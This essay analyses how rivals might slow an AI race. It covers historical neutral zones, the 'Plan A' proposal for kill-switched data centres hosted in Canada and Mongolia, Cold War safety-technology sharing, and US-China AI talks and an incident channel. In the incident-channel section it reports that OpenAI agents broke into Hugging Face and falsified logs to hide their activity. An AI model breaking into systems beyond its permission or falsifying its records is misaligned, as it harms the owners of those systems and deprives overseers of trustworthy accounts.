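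Ten countries then signed a convention to keep the islands unfortified and neutral in wartime. Finland gave up the right to build bases on the islands, though they were its own territory, and Sweden accepted their loss. The League's council was supposed to decide how to respond to violations. The Soviet Union, the country most likely to want a base there, did not sign.

Finland put troops on the Åland Islands when the Soviet Union attacked it in 1939, as the 1921 convention allowed in an emergency. In 1940 it agreed with Moscow to demilitarise them again and to let a Soviet consulate monitor this. It rearmed them in 1941 and disarmed them again after the war. Nobody has invaded the islands since 1921, and Finland kept them demilitarised when it joined NATO in 2023. An arrangement that permits limited self-defence may survive a war even if it isn't fully observed during it. The islands' self-government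 also helped, because it gave residents a reason to support the settlement.

### Antarctica and its inspectors

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Seven of the twelve claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The treaty froze these claims. Countries did not have to give them up, but could not strengthen them by building more stations.

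The Antarctic Treaty has no outside guarantor. Instead, each of the main parties can send observers to any station at any time to inspect all its buildings and equipment. Observers may also inspect ships and aircraft while they load or unload. American inspectors visited Soviet stations in 1964. The treaty survived the Falklands War of 1982, in which two of its members fought each other just north of the area it covers. Both continued to take part in its meetings.

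The Soviet Union agreed to these inspections in Antarctica at a time when it was resisting them at home. Talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed in the early 1960s partly because Moscow would accept no more than two or three inspections a year on its territory, while Washington wanted at least seven. Soviet leaders had nothing important to hide in Antarctica. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspection of a place neither needs for its defence, but not that they would accept it in their best AI laboratories.

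### When a buffer is likely to hold

Whether the rules held in each of these cases depended a good deal on what a rival would gain by breaking them. Antarctica offered almost no military advantage, while Belgium offered Germany a chance to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn its army against Russia. The gain can also rise long after everyone has signed, so a promise that is easy to keep at first, as the promise to respect Belgium's neutrality was in 1839, may be hard to keep later. A neutral site that holds only records of past AI work would be a much less tempting target than one with the latest models and the chips to run them.

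Belgium in 1870 and the Rhineland in 1936 suggest that a guarantee works better when a named country has said exactly what it will do and has the forces to do it. Fortna's results, the best statistical evidence available, support outside guarantees and monitoring more generally. The evidence that an effective host government matters comes from a handful of histories. Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, so the host's own army is probably not enough. The host also needs neighbours who prefer it to stay independent, as both blocs did with Austria.

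Even a buffer that meets all these conditions works by obstructing an army, and an AI developer does not have to cross anyone's territory to get ahead. China and the United States already have an ocean between them, and both can train larger models at home. A neutral country between them would not slow that work. It could matter only if the rivals kept something they needed there, such as a large share of their chips, or used it to check what each was doing at home.

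The closest AI equivalent to the distance a buffer zone provides is breakout time, the time a violator would need to reach a decisive capability. If an agreement keeps both sides eight months away from that capability, and inspectors notice a violation after five months, the other side has three months to respond. But Epoch AI estimates that better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months. Unless the parties tighten the limits, in less than a year the same chips could do the eight months of work in four, and a violator would finish a month before the inspectors noticed.

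## Placing each side's AI data centres in third countries

If the United States and China kept most of their chips within each other's reach, a government that broke an AI agreement could lose most of its computing power. This idea is part of Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

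In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI companies keep working, but they have to publish their research methods, and each government can inspect the other's data centres. In the mid-2030s both countries stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They then use it to work out how to build stronger AI safely.

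### What would stand in Canada and Mongolia

A long slowdown could make a later race more dangerous, because factories would keep making chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, developers might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they stopped.

Plan A would therefore make each side's new chips easy for the other to destroy. Data centres built after the deal could have a kill switch held by the rival, be located in a third country near the rival, or both. American companies would build in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies in Canada, next to the United States. China could then destroy American chips without attacking American territory, which might avoid a war. But it would have to expect to lose its own new data centres in return, so the AI Futures Project calls the arrangement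 mutually assured compute destruction.

Canada and Mongolia suit the plan because the rival can easily reach them. Neither is neutral in the way Switzerland might be, since Canada is a military ally of the United States and Mongolia's only neighbours are China and Russia.

The share of each country's compute at risk from its rival would grow over time, since the rule covers only new data centres. The share would be zero on the day of signing, about 90 per cent once a country had 10 times as much compute as on that day, and 99 per cent once it had 100 times as much.

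### Why a hostage makes a promise believable

Rulers once secured treaties by sending a son to live at the other ruler's court, where he would suffer if his father broke his word. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that the nuclear balance was a modern version of this custom, since each superpower's cities lay within range of the other's weapons. In 1983 another economist, Oliver Williamson, applied the idea to business. He argued that a supplier asked to build a special factory for one customer has more reason to trust that customer if the customer would also lose something by cancelling.

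Suppose that cheating on an AI agreement would gain a government G, and that its hostage is worth H. Let d be the chance that its rival catches it in time and destroys the hostage. Cheating does not pay if

d × H > G.

If G is 40 and H is 100, inspectors have to catch more than 40 per cent of such attempts. If H is 400, they have to catch more than 10 per cent. A valuable hostage can therefore make up for weak inspection, but only if the cheating side cannot win before it loses the hostage.

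Williamson also saw that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. He advised a king who loved two daughters equally to hand over the ugly one, because the other ruler would be less likely to want her for himself. AI chips make poor hostages by this standard, since they are as useful to a thief as to their owner. China would have a reason to capture a working data centre in Mongolia even if the United States had kept every promise. Plan A is therefore right to prefer destruction to capture, because a kill switch that ruined the chips would leave the rival with nothing to use.

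### How much time the loss of chips would buy

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forbidden project needs 50 unit-years of compute, where a unit-year is the work one unit of chips does in a year. A government with 100 units can finish it in six months. If 80 of those units are abroad and its rival destroys them on the first day, the project will take two and a half years on the remaining 20.

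If the government had only those 20 units when it signed the deal, the rule on new data centres keeps its breakout time at 30 months instead of letting the growth of its compute cut it to six. This is what Kokotajlo means by returning to the situation before the deal.

The table adds two complications. The rival may take three months to notice the project, by which time half the work is done. Researchers may also keep finding better methods. The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimate that better methods halve the computing needed every eight months.

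| What happens | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|
| The rival does nothing | 6 months |
| It destroys 80 units on the first day | 30 months |
| It destroys 80 units after three months | 18 months |
| It destroys 80 units on the first day, but methods keep improving | about 15 months |
| It destroys 80 units after three months, and methods keep improving | about 10 months |

In the last row, the rival has only seven months to respond after destroying the chips. The AI Futures Project wants to avoid this by having regulators hold back research into better methods, so that AI improves mainly by adding chips, which a government can destroy, rather than through ideas, which it cannot take back. Publishing all research should also discourage companies from paying for new methods, because their competitors would get them for free. According to a reader in the AI Futures Project's online discussion,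 one of the authors has conceded that most of the slowdown in methods would have to come from regulators.

### Chips hidden at home

A government could also keep some chips secret, out of reach of both inspectors and missiles. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, reports the project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project also estimates that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

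In another, smaller version, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. A reader asked why such a project would need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence when, without a deal, the leading developers would have been only a year away. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives most progress and that a covert project would have very little of it.

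Half of the 200 million chips would be used for AI research, so the hidden project would have one two-hundredth of the leading developers' combined research compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the hidden project would need 200 years to match one year of their work. The 14-year estimate must therefore include large gains from better methods or diminishing returns from extra chips. Either way, it could be wrong by many years. A hidden project could also read everything that the open ones published.

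Placing data centres abroad would also help deter secret projects, because a government that ran one would risk losing all its data centres abroad, even though the secret chips were safe. But its rival would still have to find the project, and Plan A is optimistic about how soon inspection tools will be ready. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring declared data centres to take one or two years, while Scher and colleagues expected secure hardware to take two to five. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

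### What the hosts would want

Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations. Host governments would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees, access to the technology and a share of the profits. According to Astral Codex Ten, though, countries that joined later would get data centres on their territory, access to AI and part of the wealth it created in exchange for following the rules.

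A government would have clear reasons to host the data centres but less reason to let a foreign power destroy them. If the United States fired missiles at a Chinese data centre in Alberta, it would be attacking Canada unless Canada had given permission in advance. A Canadian government might give that permission in a treaty but withdraw it in a crisis, with thousands of its citizens at work in the buildings. Once both great powers depended on the host, it could also seize the chips or threaten to.

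Mongolia has a more basic problem, which is a shortage of electricity. Its entire power grid supplies about 2 gigawatts, according to a reader who asked the chatbot Grok. A million H100s need roughly 1.4 gigawatts, including servers and cooling, so the whole grid could run about 1.4 million of them, less than 1 per cent of the 200 million in the scenario. Newer chips do more work per watt, but not nearly enough to close that gap.

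The AI Futures Project replied that AI would need new power stations wherever the data centres were, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia. That answers the objection about the grid, but every American chip, turbine and spare part would have to travel through or over China or Russia. China could put pressure on the site for years by delaying trains, without breaking the agreement.

### Reasons to strike first

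The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a government could destroy its rival's data centres for reasons that have nothing to do with AI safety. If China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage over America from a collapse that hurt both.

Suppose, for illustration, that if all the new data centres were destroyed, the United States would lose 30 units and China 10. China would gain overall if it valued each unit of American loss at more than a third of a unit of its own. If both would lose 20, China would gain only if it cared more about hurting the United States than about avoiding its own losses. The two sides' data centres would therefore have to be worth about the same to their owners. An equal number of chips would not ensure that, because one economy might come to depend on AI much faster than the other.

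A crisis would make striking first more tempting. Each government might expect the other to strike and want to strike first while its own chips were still running, much as Germany hurried through Belgium in 1914. The plan reduces this danger because a first strike captures nothing and does not save the attacker's own data centres. The other side can still press its switch or launch its missiles. Both safeguards depend on the switches and missiles surviving a surprise attack, so each side would have to protect them as carefully as nuclear powers protect their submarines.

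Mistakes may be a greater danger than deliberate attacks. According to the same post, radar can detect a nuclear launch, and both sides know this. Nobody has an equivalent way to detect a forbidden leap in AI. The warning might come from a panel of experts who disagreed, and an unstable leader might not wait for them. If the yearly chance of a false alarm serious enough to set off the destruction were 3 per cent, the chance over 10 years would be about 26 per cent.

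Destroying a data centre by remote switch might hurt nobody, but the results of a strike would be much less predictable, and attackers had already hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026. A missile strike on a Mongolian site with American engineers inside could start the war that the location was meant to prevent. American soldiers guarding the site would make an attack deadlier, and Chinese soldiers guarding it could take the chips before anyone objected. It would be better to use unarmed inspectors from both countries and give them time to evacuate before any strike.

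### When the hostage becomes the economy

Plan A's success would make its threat to destroy the data centres harder to carry out. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. Astral Codex Ten explains that the dividend is tied to compute. Destroying the data centres would therefore eliminate most people's income in both countries.

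A threat that large should deter a government from openly abandoning the deal. It would be much less believable as a response to one laboratory running a forbidden experiment for a week. China would not wreck its own economy over that, and American officials would know it. A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion expects cheating to consist of small, deniable violations that never quite justify retaliation.

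Giving each building its own off switch would help by allowing smaller punishments. A government could disable one building after a minor violation and threaten to disable more if it continued. The other side would retaliate in proportion, and both would still have most of their data centres to lose if the deal collapsed. The governments would have to agree beforehand on which violations deserved which response, or a small punishment could easily escalate.

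### Models that outlast their data centres

Destroying a data centre does not destroy the models trained there, because their owner could keep copies of the weights at home. The owner would also know every research method published during the slowdown. Kokotajlo himself says that perhaps not all the progress would be reversible.

In the breakout example, the government that loses 80 of its 100 units can run only a fifth as many copies of its best model. But that model may be far better than anything it had when the deal began. Since AI systems now help to build their successors, 20 units running a model as good as the best human experts could do more research than the same chips did before the deal. The race would then resume from a more advanced point than where it stood when the deal began.

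A hostage of this kind therefore protects a short deal better than a long one. It would also do little to stop a government from using its existing models for spying or cyberattacks, which need far fewer chips than training a new model.

Another reader worried that more developers would be able to race if the deal failed. Plan A encourages companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders, so that no one company or government has too much power. If the deal collapsed, dozens of laboratories might know how to attempt superintelligence, up from two or three before. The AI Futures Project accepts some of this risk to spread power more widely.

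### Owners, investors and legislatures

Private companies own most American data centres, and they would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on buildings that a foreign government had the right to destroy. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so the US government would probably have to guarantee the investment. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that private ownership of AI companies is compatible with any deal with China. He thinks a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the companies.

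Investors might react badly as soon as the two governments announced the deal. One participant in the online discussion guessed that the fall in share prices would be 30 to 50 per cent as large as if governments dismantled the whole chip industry, partly because investors would dislike putting data centres in Mongolia under the threat of Chinese bombing. Another replied that investors would also see a good chance of the pause ending soon. Nobody has tested either guess, but even the milder one would mean a crash that few presidents would choose.

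A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario more or less assumes that governments adopt its recommendations. He uses it to examine what would happen if they did. This is a reasonable way to find faults in a policy, but it is not evidence that anyone would accept it. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5 to 20 per cent.

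China's consent is uncertain for different reasons. In the scenario, Beijing agrees because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such an intrusive deal because it was that far behind. Kokotajlo answers that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both governments have to want it at the same time. The best time may be when each thinks it could lose the race, and that period might not last long.

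### Who decides what is allowed?

The most damaging criticism in that post is that Plan A covers punishment at length but barely covers how to settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

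Governments usually sign agreements to have less to fight about, but this one would turn every argument about a training method into a dispute between two leaders who could each wreck the other's economy. According to the post, this could lead to regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The post also argues that the two probably couldn't agree on a procedure, because they could deadlock if only they voted, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

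Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. He thinks open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle each case as it arose.

He may be right about the openness, since rivals who can see a dangerous experiment can at least discuss it. The threat of destruction is harder to defend without rules. In the hostage formula, d is the chance that the rival punishes cheating, but a government also has to consider the chance of being punished when it has not cheated. If that chance is nearly as high, keeping the promise does little to protect the hostage. Even simple rules would help, such as a fixed limit on the compute used in a training run, a waiting period before any destruction, and a ban on new methods until both governments approve them. The ban would let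 either side block progress indefinitely, but the chips would keep running during a deadlock.

### Other ways to slow a new race

In 2025, before Plan A came out, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Their version is quicker to set up than Plan A because it needs no treaty or host country. Each state would attack its rival's projects wherever they were, but the target might be in Texas or Inner Mongolia, where a strike is much more likely to start a war than one on a data centre in a third country.

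Another reader suggests that governments instead destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories that make them and the lithography machines that print their circuits. Rebuilding the industry might then take 10 to 20 years. China's experience suggests that 10 years is plausible. By one reader's account, China has been trying to build its own version of the most advanced lithography machine since about 2019 and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028.

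Kokotajlo thinks dismantling the industry could be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that 100,000 hidden chips might be decisive in a world without data centres, though they would matter little in a world full of them. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years of use, and the hidden project could not replace them. Dismantling the industry would also leave no data centres to seize as hostages or bomb by mistake. But the world would lose most of the benefits of AI, and makers of ordinary computers would suffer too.

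A less drastic version would let researchers keep improving their methods but tightly restrict the supply of chips. One commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on research, because officials can count chips more reliably than they can judge ideas. It would also leave fewer new chips to place abroad as hostages. But better methods could eventually make the permitted chips powerful enough to be dangerous.

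Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of steps. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. The United States could begin without persuading Canada, Mongolia or China, and could stop if China did not follow. In the meantime, it would have no Chinese data centres within reach and would have to rely on its existing lead.

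## Safety technology shared between rivals, from nuclear weapons to AI

A government that would never put its chips within a rival's reach may still help that rival avoid an accident. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union shared safety technology while building missiles to use against each other. AI companies and governments have also begun to share some safety technology, with even fewer obligations.

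### Locks for the other side's bombs

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. American laboratories developed the first ones around 1960, when the United States kept many of its weapons on allied bases in Europe. The physicist Harold Agnew toured those bases with members of Congress in 1960 and recalled allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

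In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department official, spoke publicly about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and American experts explained the idea to Soviet ones. The United States helped out of self-interest, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. It shared the principle but kept its codes and warhead designs secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The Soviet Union built its own locks, though it is hard to say how much the American advice influenced them.

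In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when rivals succeed in sharing safety technology. He argues that a country can share a simple technology by explaining the basic idea, while a complex one requires long contact between technicians, because written instructions leave out much of what the technicians know. That contact can expose secrets, so governments tend to allow it only when experts on both sides already have a record of working together.

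By the 1990s the locks were buried deep in a warhead's electronics, so fully explaining one meant explaining part of the warhead. The United States declined to share them with China in that decade and with Pakistan after 2001. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Pakistan instead accepted equipment and training for guarding its nuclear sites.

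Russia received much more help in the 1990s. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories, who already knew one another, worked together to improve the fences, sensors and stock records at Russian nuclear sites. Most of this work stopped at the end of 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. American and Chinese officials opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Continuing programmes like these can end when relations worsen, but each country keeps the ideas it has already received.

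The locks made an accidental war less likely, but they did not slow the arms race. In Europe they may even have made it easier to continue, because they addressed a complaint that Congress might otherwise have pressed. The number of American nuclear weapons there more than doubled during the 1960s, to about 7,000. The increase was mainly for military reasons, so it is only weak evidence that safer weapons led to more of them.

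### Rescue satellites

Cospas-Sarsat is a satellite system that finds ships, aircraft and hikers in distress. In 1979, the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France agreed to build it. A beacon sends a radio signal, and a passing satellite measures how the signal's frequency changes as the satellite approaches and moves away. A ground station uses that change to locate the beacon, then alerts the nearest rescue service.

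The four countries shared the signal format, the frequencies and the distress data, so any member's ground station could use any member's satellites. Each superpower built and launched its own satellites. The Soviet receivers flew on navigation satellites and the American ones on weather satellites, and neither side had to show the other how the rest of the spacecraft worked.

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan a month after the first agreement. In 1982 the Reagan administration let a broader agreement on space cooperation with Moscow lapse, but the rescue system went ahead. That September a Soviet satellite helped Canadian rescuers find three people whose light aircraft had crashed in British Columbia. Russia has remained a partner since invading Ukraine in 2022. Overall, the system has helped save more than 60,000 people.

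Cospas-Sarsat has lasted because every member benefits and none can use the shared data as a weapon. A country that left would put its own sailors at risk and do little harm to its rival, since the remaining members would still have their satellites. A shared format for reporting AI accidents could have the same advantages. But Cospas-Sarsat did not slow a race, because the superpowers had not been competing to find lost sailors.

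### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, has a shared monitoring network with headquarters in Vienna. About 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories around the world are working. Some detect shock waves in the ground, sea or air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles. The headquarters collects the measurements and gives every member the same data. Governments keep their warhead designs secret, and the larger powers also withhold the best results from their own spy satellites and sensors.

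The treaty has never come into force, because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it. The network operates anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would keep its stations running.

The network is vulnerable because each country hosts its own stations. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation. Two days later the radioactivity stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna, and two more soon followed. Other countries noticed the gap within days, but Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary. Any AI monitoring system with equipment in the suspect's own data centres could stop reporting in the same way, just when others most needed its data, though the gap would at least be visible.

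This arrangement restrained competition more than the locks or the rescue satellites did, because a government that cannot test has trouble developing radically new warheads. Moscow had stopped testing in 1990 and Washington in 1992, before the network existed, so the network is only partly responsible for the restraint. It lets each government check that the others are still not testing, which makes it easier for each to continue its own moratorium.

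### The missile-warning centre that never opened

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway and thought it might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to order a nuclear attack. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar operators.

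Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would compare warnings of missile launches. Each side would share processed information, such as when and roughly where a missile had taken off, but not the raw readings from its satellites and radars, which could have revealed what those sensors could not detect.

The idea had already worked on a small scale. Around New Year 2000, when people feared that old software would misread the date, Russian officers spent about three weeks at an air base in Colorado watching American warning data with their hosts. They saw short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya.

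The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments first argued about whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would pay if a contractor caused damage, then fell out over missile defence and much else. Governments can usually settle a tax dispute when they badly want the result. But unlike the New Year centre, the permanent Moscow centre had no deadline and no danger that both sides feared, so officials could let a minor dispute run until relations were too poor to settle it.

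### What AI companies and friendly governments have promised

American AI companies share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities. The agreement gives the Forum no power to hold back a member's product, and no Chinese company was a member at the time.

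Government institutes also test models together. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 but published their report about two weeks after the release. An international network of institutes had already tried a joint exercise using British and Singaporean software, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. Such tests help governments learn to compare results and may lead a company to fix a fault. But a poor result did not oblige anyone to delay a release, and China was not a founding member of the network.

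An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company and can watch its decisions as it makes them, would see more. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators when Amodei published his September essay, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. A company can still ignore an evaluator's advice or end the arrangement, but this would be embarrassing if the evaluator were free to tell the public. The terms of that freedom therefore matter more than the number of evaluators.

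On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but a company that wants to move faster can write looser rules.

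None of these arrangements requires a developer to wait for a competitor, or gives it any assurance that a competitor will wait. The company in the month-of-testing example would have no reason to act differently unless an arrangement did both.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised that the talks would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence, as in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

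The two governments disagree about when the talks began. China's commerce ministry says the first took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American administration described the November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of that meeting, but it is unclear whether it went ahead.

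Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

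The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. The agreement resembles the promise Xi and President Joe Biden made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise included a way to check compliance or addressed how fast a country builds its next model.

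The dialogue may also be fragile because it is part of the trade negotiations. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the two sides start raising tariffs again, the same officials will have to fight over trade and keep the AI talks going. The advantage is that these officials are senior enough to reach both presidents and already meet often.

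### Who answers the alert?

The announcement of the US-China AI incident channel gave no starting date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). It also did not specify which incidents count or what each side must tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

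In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says he thinks one likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for using the channel and hire technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed for the article, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

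To see what an alert could achieve, suppose an AI agent from China has shut down an American hospital, and officials in Washington think there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing ordered it. They expect that after a real accident China would report it within hours 90 per cent of the time. After a deliberate attack, it would falsely claim an accident 30 per cent of the time. If a report arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

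(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25 per cent.

If no report arrives, the same reasoning raises the chance of an attack to 88 per cent. If the Chinese official on duty was asleep, or the company had not told the government, the missing report could make an accident look more like an attack than it would have with no channel. The Norwegian rocket incident shows how easily a message can fail to reach the people who need it.

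The report would be more convincing if it included hard-to-fake evidence, such as records of what the agent did. If this cut the chance of a successful lie from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the chance that the attack was deliberate, given a report, would be only about 5 per cent. But detailed records would also show how capable the agent was, which might lead a close rival to hurry. The government also might not have reliable records to send. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA.

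A working channel could therefore prevent an accident from turning into a war, which would justify paying a few engineers to staff it overnight. It would do little to reduce the pressure to release the next agent before anyone understood the accident. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes deeper cooperation harder.

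### Which safety topics could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues examined four kinds of technical work that the United States and China might do together. They asked whether each could speed up AI development everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. The table summarizes their answers.

| | Speeds up AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
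|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Possible if a check reveals something new about a model | Possible through inspections or chip details | A hidden flaw could fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | No direct opening, but states may bend standards their way |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Less likely to go unnoticed | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misused computing power and backdoors |
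| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible through methods that draw out a model's full ability | Likely for cyber and weapons tests | Possible in joint tests with access to models |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier subjects for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the subjects within each pair, and they don't say that rivals should avoid the harder pair.

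Sharing methods for testing what a model can do may also help a rival improve its own model, because a good tester has to get a model to do its best. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. Tests of whether an AI can help to build a biological weapon may also reveal dangerous knowledge, because people who know how to build one have to write the questions. Rivals could start with less sensitive tests, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers in several languages.

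Verification avoids much of this because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another with cameras of an agreed resolution. The comparison is also discouraging, because the United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Jointly developed equipment could still contain a hidden flaw, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest designing it in the open and paying outsiders to find faults.

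RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It uses the history of the nuclear locks to argue that America may want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit, but that avoiding technical subjects may be less risky. It prefers risk management procedures and incident reporting. Both studies favour protocols and differ mainly on whether rivals' engineers should work together on verification.

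One Cold War case supports the engineers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It went unratified for years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its tests and compare methods, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The measurements removed a technical excuse for rejecting the treaty, but they were not solely responsible for its ratification, because better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev had made the experiment possible.

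Bucknall and colleagues rank the subjects only by the dangers of working together and leave the benefits for others to assess. The easiest subject to cooperate on may also be the least useful. Two governments could quickly agree on a definition of an "AI incident" without changing any company's release date. Work on verification could take years and still matter more, because a limit on AI development is worth little to either side unless each can check that the other is complying.

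### Slower, or only safer to run?

A company that saves testing time with a shared safety tool can release its model sooner or spend the time on tests it used to skip. Either choice may be safer than before, but running the extra tests means giving up the earlier release, and a competitor's progress will push the company towards releasing sooner.

Safer models can also do more total harm if companies use many more of them, as in the race model where companies take more risks when safety is easier to achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry releases 10 powerful agents a year and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, which gives 0.2 expected accidents a year. If a shared tool halves that chance but companies then release 30 agents a year, the expected number rises to 0.3.

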